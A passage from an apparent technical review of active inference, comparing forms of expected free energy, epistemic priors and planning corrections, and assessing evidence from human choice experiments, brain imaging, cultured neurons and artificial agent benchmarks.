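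The literature writes G in several ways, and a justification for one form does not automatically apply to the others. Champion and colleagues call the task of deriving all of them from one definition the unification problem. Of the four forms they consider, three are familiar: risk over observations plus ambiguity, the form with information gain that is equal to it, and risk over states plus ambiguity, which is never lower than the other two. The fourth, expected energy minus entropy, is −E[ln p̃(o,s)] − H[q(s|π)]. It equals the form with risk over states, and its entropy term favours plans that keep many states within reach.

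| Starting definition | Has a justification | Forms it yields |
|---|---|---|
| Risk over observations plus ambiguity | No | All four, two of them only as upper bounds |
| Risk over states plus ambiguity | Yes | Only the two based on states |

The justification in the second row assumes that the agent will reach its preferred states at some future time. This starting point does not yield the form that contains information gain, because minimising a lower bound on a quantity does not minimise the quantity itself. The first starting point yields every form, but its only support is its intuitive appeal. Even with the first starting point, the unification is loose, because the plan with the lowest upper bound need not have the lowest G. The unification also requires preferences over observations to match some set of preferences over states, and the strong preference for food in the maze matches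 no such set.

All four forms agree if every state produces its own distinct observation with certainty. The arms of the maze do not meet this condition, because even the correct arm is empty on 10% of visits. Champion and colleagues discuss a physical derivation that Friston and colleagues published in 2023 for systems with almost no random fluctuations. The condition holds in these systems, and Friston and colleagues accept that ambiguity is redundant there. They keep it in applications so that agents will seek out unambiguous situations, a design choice that does not follow from the derivation.

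Champion and colleagues conclude that F and G are very different quantities, and they report that the field now recognises this.

### Writing G into the model as priors

A newer approach makes F the only objective and changes the model. Nuijten and colleagues, who tested fixed and contingent plans in the Reactivity Maze, add three "epistemic priors" to a generative model that already includes preferences over states. With θ for the unknown parameters of the model, the priors are

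p̃(π) ∝ exp(H[q(s|π)])

p̃(s) ∝ exp(−E[H[q(o|s,θ)]])

p̃(o,s) ∝ exp(D[q(θ|o,s)‖q(θ|s)])

The first makes a plan more probable if it leaves many future states open. The second favours states whose observations are predictable, and the third favours observations from which the agent would learn about the parameters.

F contains minus the average logarithm of everything in the model, so each exponent enters F with its sign reversed. For a given plan, the preferences and priors contribute

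−E[ln p_C(s)] − H[q(s|π)] + ambiguity − novelty

The first two terms together are the risk over states. The total free energy is therefore the average G of the agent's plans, plus a complexity cost for changing beliefs, plus a constant. The belief over plans that minimises this total is a softmax of −G and the complexity cost, combined with any ordinary prior over plans.

In the maze, the agent is equally uncertain about the food's side under each of its three plans, so the first prior gives them equal probability. The second prior makes the cue location e^0.325, or about 1.38, times as probable as either arm, because each arm has an ambiguity of 0.325 nats and the cue has none. The third prior has no effect because the agent already knows its model.

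### A separate correction for wishful planning

Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026), in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, rewrite the priors as explicit additions to F. For each future step t, the priors add

2H[q(oₜ|sₜ,θ)] − H[q(sₜ|sₜ₋₁,aₜ)] − H[q(oₜ|sₜ)]

One copy of H[q(oₜ|sₜ,θ)] is the ambiguity. Adding the other copy to −H[q(oₜ|sₜ)] gives the negative of the novelty. The middle term turns a score based on expected log preference into one based on risk.

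Even with these additions, minimising F is not yet proper planning, because the agent can still count on luck, as in KL control. Suppose it can choose between a sure outcome with a log preference of 2 and a gamble with a 0.2 probability of an outcome with log preference 5 and a 0.8 probability of one with log preference 0. The gamble's average log preference is 1. Inference multiplies each outcome's probability by the exponential of its log preference and adds the results for each option, which gives e² = 7.4 for the sure outcome and 0.2e⁵ + 0.8 = 30.5 for the gamble. The agent therefore gambles with probability 0.80 and, when it does, expects to win with probability 0.97.

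The remedy comes from work by Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues in 2024. It adds the entropy of each action given the state before it:

H[q(aₜ|sₜ₋₁)]

F contains this entropy with a minus sign, so without the correction, staying undecided lowers F. The correction cancels the entropy term and leaves, apart from the information terms, minus the expected log preference, so the agent prefers the sure outcome. This works only if the agent's predictions follow its transition probabilities. If it could also revise its beliefs about chance, it would still choose the gamble, which would score ln 30.5 = 3.4 against 2 for the sure outcome.

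The full planning objective therefore consists of F, the three terms from the priors and the planning correction. Some of the added entropy terms are positive and others negative, so the agent has to minimise over some of its auxiliary distributions and maximise over others. The usual convergence guarantees for belief propagation do not cover this case. The researchers damped the updates, tuning the damping separately for each method and environment, and the calculation then usually settled within 150 rounds.

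### What each term contributes

The researchers tested the terms by adding them one at a time in three grid worlds with an unknown layout.

In Frozen Lake, the agent has to cross a grid with hidden holes, and its sensors get noisier with distance. It can use one step to switch on a scan mode that makes all later observations nearly certain, although it prefers not to be in that mode. In RockSample, three rocks on a 4 × 4 grid may each be good or bad. The agent can take a single noisy reading of a rock from a distance, sample the rock for a reward or a penalty, or leave and collect a fixed reward. In Wumpus World, the agent looks for gold while avoiding pits and a monster, with breezes, smells and glitter as clues. A scan makes these clues more reliable for one step, but even a clear breeze does not show which neighbouring square holds the pit.

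| Method (1,000 episodes per environment) | Frozen Lake, success | RockSample, mean reward | Wumpus World, success |
|---|---|---|---|
| F with preferences only | 51.9% | 1.00 | 1.2% |
| With planning correction | 54.5% | 1.00 | 5.5% |
| With planning correction and state term | 50.0% | 1.00 | 24.0% |
| Alternating method, without novelty | 95.6% | 1.00 | 5.0% |
| All terms | 95.9% | 4.01 | 40.7% |

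The observation terms account for most of the difference. In RockSample, the agent with all the terms was the only one to check any rocks, and it collected 98.7% of the good ones. The others walked straight to the exit. The state term helped only in Wumpus World, where the agent's moves sometimes slip. The planning correction brought small gains here, although it had been decisive in the DoorKey test.

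The alternating method recalculates the priors between rounds of inference and leaves out the novelty prior. It does well in Frozen Lake, where scanning permanently reduces ambiguity, but not in the other two environments, where a sensing action affects one observation and is useful for what it reveals about the layout. The researchers conclude that an agent has to optimise its beliefs and the added terms jointly to account for novelty. Their comparison can't establish this, because the alternating method lacks both joint optimisation and the novelty prior. Testing an alternating method with the novelty prior would show which difference matters.

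The results also don't show that an agent needs an information term to explore. All these agents hold their beliefs about the layout fixed during planning, so they cannot foresee that a reading would let them sample only the good rocks. Sampling an unchecked rock loses reward on average, so without the novelty term they have no reason to check one. An exact planner would check the rocks for the reward alone, because checking increases reward, as the full agent's average of 4.01 shows. The novelty term makes up for the agents' lack of foresight, as the information bonus did for fixed plans in the two-move maze.

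### One objective or two

The epistemic priors give active inference a single function to minimise, so the agent can use one set of inference methods for both stages and does not need a tree search. One kind of computation can largely serve both perception and planning, although the mixture of minimising and maximising makes planning harder.

Nuijten and colleagues write that they constructed the priors so that F would split into G and complexity, so the priors do not show that minimising free energy leads to G. The same method works for any cost function K. If a modeller gives each plan a prior proportional to exp(−K), minimising F will minimise the average K plus complexity. Reversing the sign in the second prior makes each arm of the maze 1.38 times as probable as the cue location, and the resulting agent seeks ambiguous observations. Both this agent and the original minimise their free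 energy, so the original's preference for information comes from the modeller's choice of prior.

The epistemic priors also differ from ordinary ones because they depend on q, the belief the agent is trying to find. In perception, the model stays fixed while the agent adjusts its belief to fit it, so a low F means a good fit. With epistemic priors, changing the belief also changes the model, so the agent can lower F by changing what the belief is supposed to fit. The proof treats the priors' normalising factors as constants, but these also depend on q. Without normalisation, the priors are no longer probability distributions and act as penalties added to F.

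Nuijten and colleagues reply that this dependence is unavoidable, because the value of information lies in how an observation would change the agent's beliefs. They also found that the calculation converged in all their tests. Their reply explains why no fixed prior would work, but in making it they concede the main point of Millidge and colleagues, that F with an ordinary, fixed model does not make an agent curious. The epistemic priors therefore restate the second objective in the notation of the first. The planning correction is further evidence, since it does not follow from the priors and has to be added separately.

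An agent could come closer to having one objective if it stopped seeking information for its own sake. With exact beliefs and the factorisation that G uses, the free energy of the future is the expected surprise of the agent's observations under its preferences. If the agent also foresees its own belief updates, it needs no special prior to seek useful information. Even then, perception measures surprise against the probabilities the agent assigns to its observations, while planning measures it against the probabilities the agent would like them to have.

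## Tests on human choices, brain activity and cultured neurons

Experiments on people can test whether G predicts choices better than reward alone does, though not whether G follows from a deeper principle. A fair comparison is hard to arrange because information often leads to reward later, so someone who wants only the reward may look for information too.

### Keeping options open

The simplest experiment tests risk, the part of G that measures how far predicted outcomes are from preferred ones. An agent can lower risk by raising the expected log preference or the entropy of the outcomes, so unlike an agent that maximises expected utility, it tends to keep several outcomes possible.

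Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2015), in *Evidence for surprise minimization over value maximization in choice behavior*, asked 20 people not to eat for at least three and a half hours and then had them choose between pairs of lotteries. Each lottery contained one or more snacks, all equally likely, and participants knew they would receive the result of one of their choices. Suppose someone likes four snacks equally. A lottery over all four has an entropy of ln 4, or 1.39 nats, and a single guaranteed snack has an entropy of zero. At a precision of 1, an agent that minimises risk picks the lottery over the guaranteed snack with probability 0.8, while an agent that maximises expected utility picks it with probability 0.5.

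Both expected utility and entropy helped to predict what people chose, even after the researchers allowed for each person's attitude to gambling. On trials where the two theories disagreed, 75% of choices matched the predictions of risk minimisation. The preferences the model inferred from the choices correlated at 0.90 with people's own ratings of the snacks. In a control experiment, 19 people chose between sets of one to four colours and then saw one colour from the chosen set. They too tended to pick the larger set, though they gained nothing by it.

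In both experiments, entropy depended only on the number of items on offer, so a liking for variety or for longer lists would produce the same choices. The result is also weak evidence about curiosity because, as Schwartenbeck and colleagues point out, entropy-seeking in this sense is not an attempt to reduce uncertainty. The full G predicts entropy-seeking only if the model treats the prize as a hidden state, like the contents of the sealed box in the lunch example, rather than as observation noise. The study therefore supports KL control over expected utility but does not test information gain.

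### Where people look

An eye-movement task comes closer to testing information gain. In *Human visual exploration reduces uncertainty about the sensed world*, Mirza, Adams and colleagues (2018) hid a picture behind a two-by-two grid, and each quarter showed its contents only while the participant looked at it. A cat next to a bird meant "flee", a seed next to a bird meant "feed", and a seed diagonally opposite a bird meant "wait". Seeing the cat settles the category at once, but seeing the seed leaves "feed" and "wait" open until the participant works out where the bird is.

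The researchers fitted models with and without an information term and found substantial evidence for the term. Many people also followed a fixed routine that the theory did not predict, such as scanning from left to right as in reading or going clockwise around the grid, so the researchers had to add each person's most-used routine to that person's model. People who relied less on routines categorised the scenes better.

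All of these models chose one eye movement at a time. Without an information term, such a model rates all the covered quarters equally. A model that planned several movements ahead would choose the informative places even without that term, because looking there helps to get the answer right. The comparison therefore shows that people look where they will learn something, but it can't show that they value learning for its own sake.

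### Paying for a cue

*The neural correlates of novelty and variability in human decision-making* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) compared active inference with reinforcement learning in a game where 25 people collected apples over 120 trials. A safe path always gave 6 apples. A risky path gave between 0 and 12, averaging 9.6 in its good state and 2.4 in its bad state. The state changed at random from trial to trial, and on some trials participants could give a ranger one apple to learn it.

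Active inference fitted the choices better than a basic model-free learner, which repeats actions that have been rewarded, and a basic model-based learner, which uses knowledge of how the task works. The comparison used the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which balances closeness of fit against the number of parameters. Zhang and colleagues attribute the advantage partly to participants' strong tendency to ask the ranger.

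However, asking also earns more apples on average. Someone who never asks averages 6 apples on either path, while someone who asks and then takes the better path averages (9.6 + 6)/2 − 1 = 6.8. A reward maximiser who knew the odds and planned two moves ahead would therefore ask every time. The study also did not test a rival model with an exploration bonus.

The active inference model also had separate adjustable weights for novelty, information about the state and reward, whereas the theory's G counts a nat of each equally. A good fit with three free weights supports the idea that all three terms matter, but not the formula that adds them unweighted.

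One part of the data seems to go against the unweighted formula. When participants did not know the state, they chose the two paths about equally often. The size of the reward on the risky path gives an average of 0.32 nats of information about the state, but this information is useless because the state changes before the next trial. If people value each apple equally, G should still lead them to choose the risky path with a probability of 0.58 at a precision of 1. A mild dislike of gambling could hide this effect, so the result is only a hint that people ignore information they can't use.

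### Four datasets from one task

Gijsen, Grundei and Blankenburg (2022) made the broadest comparison, re-analysing four published datasets in *Active inference and the two-step task*. In the two-step task, a person first chooses between two options. Each option leads to its usual destination 70% of the time and to the other 30%. At the destination, the person chooses again, and the chances of winning drift slowly throughout the experiment. The standard model is a hybrid of model-free and model-based reinforcement learning, with no bonus for information.

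The table gives the estimated share of people whom active inference describes better than the hybrid model does. AIC, like BIC, penalises extra parameters, but less heavily.

| Dataset | People | Share by AIC | Share by BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magic Carpet | 24 | 86% | 82% |
| Spaceship | 21 | 89% | 87% |
| Online | 197 | 43% | 68% |
| Shock, two conditions | 36 | 50% and 41% | 66% and 65% |

Active inference clearly performed best on the two small datasets, but on the larger ones the result depended on which of the two measures was used. Participants in the Magic Carpet and Spaceship experiments, whose instructions explained the task with an intuitive story, made more use of the task's structure when they planned.

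The active inference model's advantage may have little to do with curiosity. The model learned a whole probability distribution for each option and gradually forgot about options it had not tried, while the hybrid model learned a single value for each. In the two datasets that favoured active inference, its advantage correlated strongly with how much people planned (0.71 and 0.63) and less with how much weight they gave to information. Gijsen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the learning rule from that of the choice rule.

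They did find that about half of all participants had preferences weak enough for information gain to affect their choices. But the model only partly reproduced how even these people explored, and they earned no more than the others. The task was poorly suited to detecting curiosity, because people learn only about the options they choose, and they mostly choose the rewarding ones. Gijsen and colleagues describe a better design by Horvath and colleagues, who separated information from reward by hiding the reward on some trials of a bandit task. People in that experiment were sensitive to a bonus calculated as an expected KL divergence, which is the same quantity as information gain.

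### Precision and dopamine

The process theory proposes that dopamine encodes precision, the agent's confidence in its plans. Most neuroscientists associate dopamine with reward prediction errors, the differences between the rewards an animal gets and those it expected. *The Dopaminergic Midbrain Encodes the Expected Certainty about Desired Outcomes* (Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2014) tested the proposal with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen.

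The analysis included 24 people who played a waiting game. Each game began with a low offer of 9 to 35 pence. The player could accept it or wait for a high offer of 80 pence, but the low offer might disappear. As the game went on, the high offer became less likely and losing everything became more likely. Players practised for an hour beforehand so that they would have nothing left to learn during the scan.

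The researchers first compared two models of the players' choices. A model that minimised risk explained 81% of the variance in choices, and a model that maximised expected utility explained 78%. The difference is small, but the risk-minimising model did better for 21 of the 24 players. It explained between 14% and 98% of the variance in each player's choices.

They then used the winning model to calculate each player's precision at every step:

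γ = α / (1 − V)

Here α is the player's baseline confidence and V is the player's expected value, defined as minus the average KL divergence between likely and desired outcomes. With α = 8, precision is 4 when V is −1 and rises toward 8 as V approaches zero. Precision therefore goes up when the high offer arrives and down when the low offer disappears.

Activity in the two midbrain areas that contain most dopamine neurons, the substantia nigra and the ventral tegmental area, rose and fell with this estimate of precision. When the researchers added expected value and the current offer as predictors, neither had a significant effect, while precision still predicted activity in the ventral tegmental area (p = 0.035 and 0.039 at its two peaks). The effect in the substantia nigra fell just short of significance.

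This result does not settle what dopamine does, although it is a measurement and was tested against a serious alternative. fMRI does not detect dopamine itself. The formula also makes precision rise whenever V rises, so confidence and expected reward nearly always move together in this game. The study also used an early version of the theory, in a game where players always knew the current state. In the 2017 model, precision changes only when observations favour some plans over others, so the result may not apply to that model.

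*Variability in Action Selection Relates to Striatal Dopamine 2/3 Receptor Availability* used positron emission tomography, a scan that can measure dopamine receptors. The study linked the number of available receptors in the striatum, a major target of dopamine neurons, to how variable people's choices were. It analysed the choices with both active inference and reinforcement learning. Both have a parameter for randomness, so the link supports the idea that dopamine affects how variable choices are, but it doesn't favour either theory.

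### Signals of information in the brain

Zhang and colleagues used electroencephalography (EEG) to record electrical brain activity from the scalps of people playing the apple game. The researchers then estimated where in the brain the signals came from and looked for correlations between the signals and each term of G.

When participants decided whether to pay the ranger, expected free energy correlated with activity in the frontal pole, at the very front of the brain. The value of learning the path's state correlated with activity in the medial orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes. When participants chose a path, expected free energy and the value of novelty both correlated with activity in the middle frontal gyrus, further up and back.

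These correlations are weak evidence that the brain calculates G. Reward alone also correlated strongly with activity in the middle frontal gyrus while people chose a path, as expected if reward makes up much of G. The researchers reported the region with the strongest correlation for each term, and many other correlations disappeared once they corrected for the number of tests. They also located the signals with an average head model instead of a scan of each person's head.

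In the published version of their work on curiosity, Schwartenbeck and colleagues cite a study that recorded from single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex and found separate groups for expected water and expected information. This fits the idea that the brain tracks both terms, but this region at least does not seem to add them into a single score.

### A simulation that resembles frontal cortex

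Some of the most striking neural results for active inference are simulations. For example, in *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience* (2026), Van de Maele, Verbelen and colleagues used a model of abstract structure to simulate a task that El-Gaby and colleagues had given to rodents. The animals had to visit four places in a repeating cycle, A, B, C, D and then A again. The cycle stayed the same when the places changed between blocks of trials. Rodents that had learned it headed quickly for A after finding D, even in a new arrangement.

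The simulated agent has two levels. The upper level learns the cycle of abstract goals, and the lower level encodes how to move around the maze. Probabilities linking the two levels specify which place currently serves as each goal. In a new block, the agent only has to relearn those probabilities. An otherwise similar agent without this separation learned a new cycle for each arrangement and generalised less well.

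Units in the model came to resemble cells that El-Gaby and colleagues had recorded in the medial frontal cortex. Some responded to progress towards a goal wherever it was, and others to combinations of goal and place. Van de Maele and colleagues, who recorded no neurons themselves, call the match qualitative and their explanation a candidate. Their comparison shows the benefit of separating abstract structure from places. A reinforcement learning agent could do this too, so the comparison doesn't show that the animals use expected free energy to choose actions.

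### Neurons that separate two sources

Cultured neurons allow a stricter test of belief updating, because researchers control everything the cells receive. Isomura, Kotani and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks*, grew cortical cells from rat embryos on a dish with 64 electrodes and stimulated them through 32 of these. Two hidden sources switched on and off independently. Each electrode in one half of the 32 copied the first source 75% of the time and the second 25% of the time, and the other half did the reverse. When only the first source was on, an average of 12 electrodes in the first half and 4 in the other were therefore active. Telling the sources apart meant separating mixed signals, as a listener does when following one voice at a noisy party.

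With training, some neurons came to respond mainly to one source and others to the other. An earlier study by Isomura and Friston (2018), *In vitro neural networks minimise variational free energy*, had asked whether such responses were consistent with ideal Bayesian inference. The new study made a prediction in advance:

1. The researchers recorded the cells' responses at the start of training and fitted a simple network model to them.
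2. They worked out the quantity that this network's activity reduces, and showed that it has the same form as variational free energy for a particular generative model.
3. From that free energy they derived how the connections should change.
4. They compared the predicted connections and responses with what the cells did later in training.

The predictions matched the results. Drugs that made the cells more or less excitable also disrupted the separation of the sources. In the model, a cell's firing threshold represents its prior belief about whether a source is on, so the researchers interpret the drugs as changing that belief.

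The experiment supports the first stage of the loop and its associated learning. It does not test the second stage, because the cells could not act and had no plans to score. It is also unclear how much the theory added, because the predicted learning rule combines Hebbian plasticity with a mechanism that keeps activity in balance, and neuroscientists already knew about both. Isomura and colleagues argue that any network of this type whose activity and connections reduce the same cost function is performing Bayesian inference. The match therefore confirms the network model, and the Bayesian interpretation follows from mathematical equivalence. *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction* calls this result the most direct evidence yet for variational inference in cultures, but also attributes the cells' original ability to separate sources to Hebbian plasticity.

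### Neurons that play Pong

Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues connected cultured human or rodent neurons to a version of the video game Pong (*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience when embodied in a simulated game-world*, 2022). Electrical pulses signalled the ball's position to the cells, and the cells' activity moved the paddle. The cells received a short, regular pulse after a hit and several seconds of random stimulation after a miss. If neurons act to keep their input predictable, they should learn to hit the ball.

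Rallies became longer after the first five minutes of play, and cultures without this feedback did not improve in the same way. The experiment is relevant to action that reduces present surprise. Nobody showed that the cells compared plans, so the experiment is not evidence for expected free energy.

Neuroscientists objected in print to the word "sentience". A critic in an online discussion also questioned the size of the effect, reading the published graphs as showing an average of about one hit per rally, only slightly more than at the start, with a paddle that covered almost half the screen. Even if the learning is real, it may have a simpler explanation. Random stimulation might disrupt whatever connections had just been active, while regular pulses leave them intact, and the cells would then improve without predicting anything.

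### Preferences that fit any behaviour

A modeller who can choose an agent's preferences freely can make active inference fit almost any choices. Suppose that in the one-move maze with a smell on the left, someone goes right 60% of the time, left 20% and to the cue 20%. Going right looks like a mistake because the food is probably on the left, but the model fits these choices perfectly at a precision of 1 if the person prefers an empty arm to food by 3.43 nats and an empty arm to the cue by 2.56 nats. Because the three probabilities must add up to one, only two are independent, and two free preferences can always match them.

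Zhang and colleagues cite the complete class theorem, which implies that for any set of choices and any reward function, there are prior beliefs under which an ideal Bayesian would make those choices. They consider this a strength because researchers can describe each person by the priors that explain their behaviour. Such descriptions are useful for comparing people, but the theorem also means that a good fit is not evidence that people reason this way. Expected utility theory can likewise fit any choices if the utilities are unrestricted.

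The freedom disappears when the preferences must stay the same in a new situation. If the smell now points right, the preferences above predict that the person will go left 60% of the time. Someone who simply likes turning right will keep going right, and the model will be wrong. The snack experiment had a similar safeguard, since people's ratings confirmed the preferences the model had inferred. Isomura and colleagues respond similarly to the charge that the free energy principle is irrefutable. They accept that it can describe data after the fact, and propose judging each application by whether it predicts new data.

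### Does the theory explain anything extra?

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes raised a different objection in an online essay. He wrote that every concrete claim he had seen about how the brain works was easier to discuss without the free energy principle. Engineers already have control theory for systems that correct themselves through feedback, and reinforcement learning already explains behaviour that pursues reward. He also argued that recognising what is out there and choosing what to do use at least partly different algorithms, so a theory that merges them obscures how the brain works.

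Roman Leventov, a writer on theories of agency, replied to each point in 2023. He regards the free energy principle as a mathematical tool that needs no evidence, and active inference as a separate theory that adds beliefs about the future and a rule for choosing actions. He values active inference for its generality, because it offers one vocabulary for goals and beliefs in very different systems and includes reinforcement learning as a special case. He accepted that perception and action may use separate algorithms, but argued that researchers should also study the combined system, because what an animal needs to do shapes what it perceives.

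Leventov offered the Pong experiment as a case where active inference explains something that is otherwise hard to explain. A uniform culture has no brain regions or pathways to refer to, so he thought the only options were to simulate every connection or use a general theory of agents. But he conceded that a form of reinforcement learning that rewards varied behaviour would be indistinguishable from active inference at this scale. The experiment therefore can't show that active inference is the better explanation. Plasticity also offers a middle ground between a full simulation and a general theory.

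Byrnes also asked for an example of something that keeps itself stable but is not an active inference agent. He had expected a room with a thermostat and a heater to be one, but Leventov had already counted it as an active inference agent. If the term covers such a room, calling a rat an active inference agent does not tell us that it weighs up plans or values information. This objection doesn't undermine Leventov's case for a shared vocabulary, but his claim to have found a better explanation needs a prediction on which active inference and its rivals disagree.

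### Observations that would count against the process theory

Researchers could test the theory by measuring how much people value various rewards, then offering them facts that cannot affect any later choice. If people minimise G, they should give up more reward for facts that resolve more uncertainty, and none for a random pattern they already know to be random. If people gave up nothing for either, or the same amount for both, the second stage of the theory would be wrong as it stands. A modeller could keep the theory by setting the weight on information to zero, but it would then be equivalent to expected utility.

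For the first stage, experimenters could test the claim that firing rates represent the probabilities of hidden states by varying a state's probability and its reward independently. The claim would fail if the firing rates of the neurons that supposedly represent the state followed the reward and not the probability. Experimenters could test dopamine's role in a similar way. If midbrain activity encodes precision, it should rise when a task makes people more confident in their plan while the expected reward stays the same.

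None of these results would refute the free energy principle itself. An experiment could show only that a particular system does not meet the principle's conditions, for example because it has no Markov blanket.

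## Performance of artificial agents built on the loop

A researcher can change one part of an artificial agent and keep the rest fixed, which is hard to do with a person or a culture of neurons. An active inference agent could outperform another agent because its model describes the task better, because G, the score it uses to choose actions, rewards information, or because it plans better. Many comparisons change several of these at once, so better performance is often weak evidence that G itself helps.

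### Neural networks in place of tables

An agent that sees camera images can't keep a table with a row for every possible image. In *Learning Perception and Planning with Deep Active Inference*, Çatal, Verbelen and colleagues (2020) instead used three neural networks, which are functions with many numbers that training adjusts to fit data. One network predicts the next hidden state from the present state and the action, as the B matrix does. Another predicts the observation from the state, as A does. The third takes the previous state, the action and the new observation and produces a belief about the present state in a single pass. All three networks are trained together to lower F.

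To score a plan, the agent simulates 100 trajectories and measures how their states and observations spread out at each step. The researchers tested it on the mountain-car problem, where it received a noisy reading of the car's position and no reading of its speed. When they gave the uncertainty term ten times its usual weight, the agent correctly backed up first. With less than the usual weight, it drove straight at the hill, which works only if the car starts fast enough.

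Çatal and colleagues call this term ambiguity, but they calculate it from the spread of all the imagined observations. That spread includes both sensor noise and uncertainty about the car's speed, and the agent could resolve only the uncertainty about speed by watching. The term therefore adds information gain to ambiguity and penalizes both, which makes the agent cautious rather than curious.

### An information term with the wrong sign

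A later agent had a similar problem, with worse effects. In *Deconstructing deep active inference*, Champion, Grześ and colleagues built an agent one network at a time to find out which parts worked. The full version had a fourth network, a critic, that learned to predict the G of each action. The agent's task was to move squares in an image to the bottom left corner, and ellipses and hearts to the bottom right.

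When the critic predicted reward alone, the agent scored 0.99 out of a maximum of 1 and collected more reward than three standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms with default settings. When the critic predicted expected free energy, the agent scored −0.02 and moved the shape down almost every time. In another test, agents trained on reward for 200,000 steps collected much less of it after the researchers added the information term at only 1% of its full weight.

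The agent's formula for G included the divergence between the state it had predicted and the state it inferred after seeing the next image. Because the agent minimised G, it preferred actions that left its beliefs unchanged. In the maze example, the smell moves the belief from 0.5/0.5 to 0.7/0.3, an information gain of 0.082 nats. The theory subtracts this gain from G, whereas the formula above would add the divergence taken in the other direction, which is 0.087 nats. The agent's preference also reinforced itself, because the more often it moved down, the better its networks predicted the result.

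Errors in belief updating can make the score wrong even when the sign is right. Suppose an agent predicts food on the left with probability 0.9 and then makes an observation that is pure noise. Its belief should stay at 0.9, and the information gain should be zero. If the agent starts its update from a 50/50 prior, it ends with a belief of 0.5, and the usual formula gives 0.9 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.1 ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.37 nats, even though a true information gain can't be negative. Champion and colleagues found the same fault in a small tabular model, where the agent's prediction did not match the prior used in its update.

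The researchers' two agents differed only in the information term, so the comparison tests their version of that term. The result is evidence against their formula, which many deep agents had borrowed, but not against seeking information. When the researchers gave the critic more layers and multiplied the reward by 1,000, the agent with the term scored 0.94, because the term had become too small to matter.

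Champion and colleagues also reviewed earlier deep agents and found that the code often didn't match the theory. One agent's formula for G needed hidden states, but its code had none. Another replaced a KL divergence with a squared error, although the two are equivalent only under conditions the agent didn't meet. The most complete agent, which Fountas and colleagues published in 2020, solved the task with the shapes, but Champion and colleagues struggled to reproduce its results in a second environment, Animal-AI.

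### A lake with two possible layouts

Sajid, Ball and colleagues tested small tabular agents on a simulated frozen lake of nine squares in *Active inference: demystified and compared*. A Frisbee lay on one of two squares and a hole was on the other. An episode scored 100 if the agent reached the Frisbee and ended if the agent fell into the hole. The layout stayed the same for all 500 episodes in one condition, while the Frisbee and the hole swapped places five times in the other.

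The comparison methods were Q-learning, which learns the value of each action in each state by trial and error, and Bayesian reinforcement learning, which learns probabilities for moves and rewards and uses them to plan.

| Agent | Fixed layout | Swapping layout |
|---|---|---|
| Active inference | 99.9 | 98.9 |
| Bayesian reinforcement learning | 99.8 | 64.4 |
| Q-learning, 10% random actions | 97.8 | 66.1 |
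| Q-learning, random actions phased out | 80.4 | 65.1 |
| Active inference without preferences | 50.0 | 50.2 |

The large gap in the second column comes from the model the researchers gave the active inference agent, which included two possible layouts as hidden states. After one fall, the agent inferred that the Frisbee had moved. The Bayesian learner had no such states and had to outweigh all its old counts, which took longer after each swap. Sajid and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian learner with explicit beliefs about the layout might do as well.

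A simple rule accounts for both of the active inference agent's scores. An agent that knows there are two layouts could guess in the first episode, then always go where the previous episode showed the Frisbee to be. It would fail the first episode half the time and fail once after each swap. Over 500 episodes, that averages 0.5 failures with a fixed layout and 5.5 with five swaps, giving scores of 99.9 and 98.9. The information term contributes almost nothing in this task because reaching either square reveals the whole layout.

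The agent also needed preferences that matched the scoring. When Sajid and colleagues let agents learn their preferences from experience, some fell into the hole repeatedly and came to prefer it. They count such an agent as successful under active inference because it behaves consistently, but it would fail any benchmark based on reward.

### Bandits separate the choice rule from the model

In a multi-armed bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among options whose chances of reward it does not know. Its choices don't affect later options, so it doesn't need to plan a route. In *An empirical evaluation of active inference in multi-armed bandits*, Marković, Stojić and colleagues (2021) gave every agent the same learning rule and varied only how the agents chose. Neither the model nor the planning method can therefore explain differences in the agents' performance.

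Their active inference agent picks the arm with the highest value of

2λμ + 1/(2ν)

where μ is the estimated chance of reward, ν is the total count for that arm, and λ is the strength of preference, written c in the maze. The second term approximates novelty. One rival, Bayesian UCB, ranks arms by an optimistic estimate that becomes more optimistic with time. The other, optimistic Thompson sampling, differs from the ordinary kind in never using a drawn value below the arm's average.

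The bandit problems had 10 to 80 arms. All arms but one gave a reward half the time, and the best one did so 5, 10 or 20 percentage points more often. When the best arm never changed, active inference performed better than the other algorithms at first. With 10 arms, this advantage lasted for up to about 10,000 choices. After that, its losses grew faster than theirs because some of the 1,000 simulated agents had permanently settled on the wrong arm.

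The agent can permanently abandon the best arm after a run of bad luck. Marković and colleagues set λ to 0.1, which worked well across most of the bandit problems. Suppose the best arm happens to look 5 percentage points worse than one the agent knows well. The difference lowers its score by 2 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.01, and its novelty bonus falls below 0.01 once its count passes 50. The agent then never tries it again. The researchers also tried reducing λ over time and letting the agent learn it, but neither change prevented this. Bayesian UCB, by contrast, eventually returns to any arm it has neglected.

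When the best arm changed at random, every 25 to 200 choices on average, active inference did better than both other algorithms in every condition with a fixed gap between the best arm and the rest. Its lead shrank as changes became more frequent or the number of arms grew. In a version that redrew all the reward probabilities after each change, Bayesian UCB beat active inference with the approximate formula for G when there were few arms and infrequent changes, but active inference with the exact calculation matched Bayesian UCB. Early exploration helps after each change, and an agent that settles on the wrong arm has less time to lose rewards before the next one.

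The test isolates the choice rule. Because every agent explored in some way, it shows when the novelty bonus works better than other kinds of exploration, but not how much the bonus helps compared with not exploring at all. The researchers also chose λ after seeing how the active inference agent performed with different values.

### Staying with one food source

In the foraging test that Mylonas and Moreno-Bote published in September 2026, the two main agents use the same model, update beliefs in the same way, and plan about 100 steps ahead with the same dynamic programming. One minimises G, and the other follows the Maximum Occupancy Principle, which in this test means keeping its future actions as varied as possible. Starvation would end that variety, so the second agent also looks for food, although it has no preference for it.

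When the two agents had similar lifespans, the rival travelled between the two food sources more than three times as often as the active inference agent. The active inference agent spent 41% of its time standing on a source, compared with 26% for the rival. At the highest precision, the active inference agent lived about nine times as long as at the lowest (4,883 steps against 539) and spent 99.8% of its time on a single source. It made fewer trips than the rival at every precision setting.

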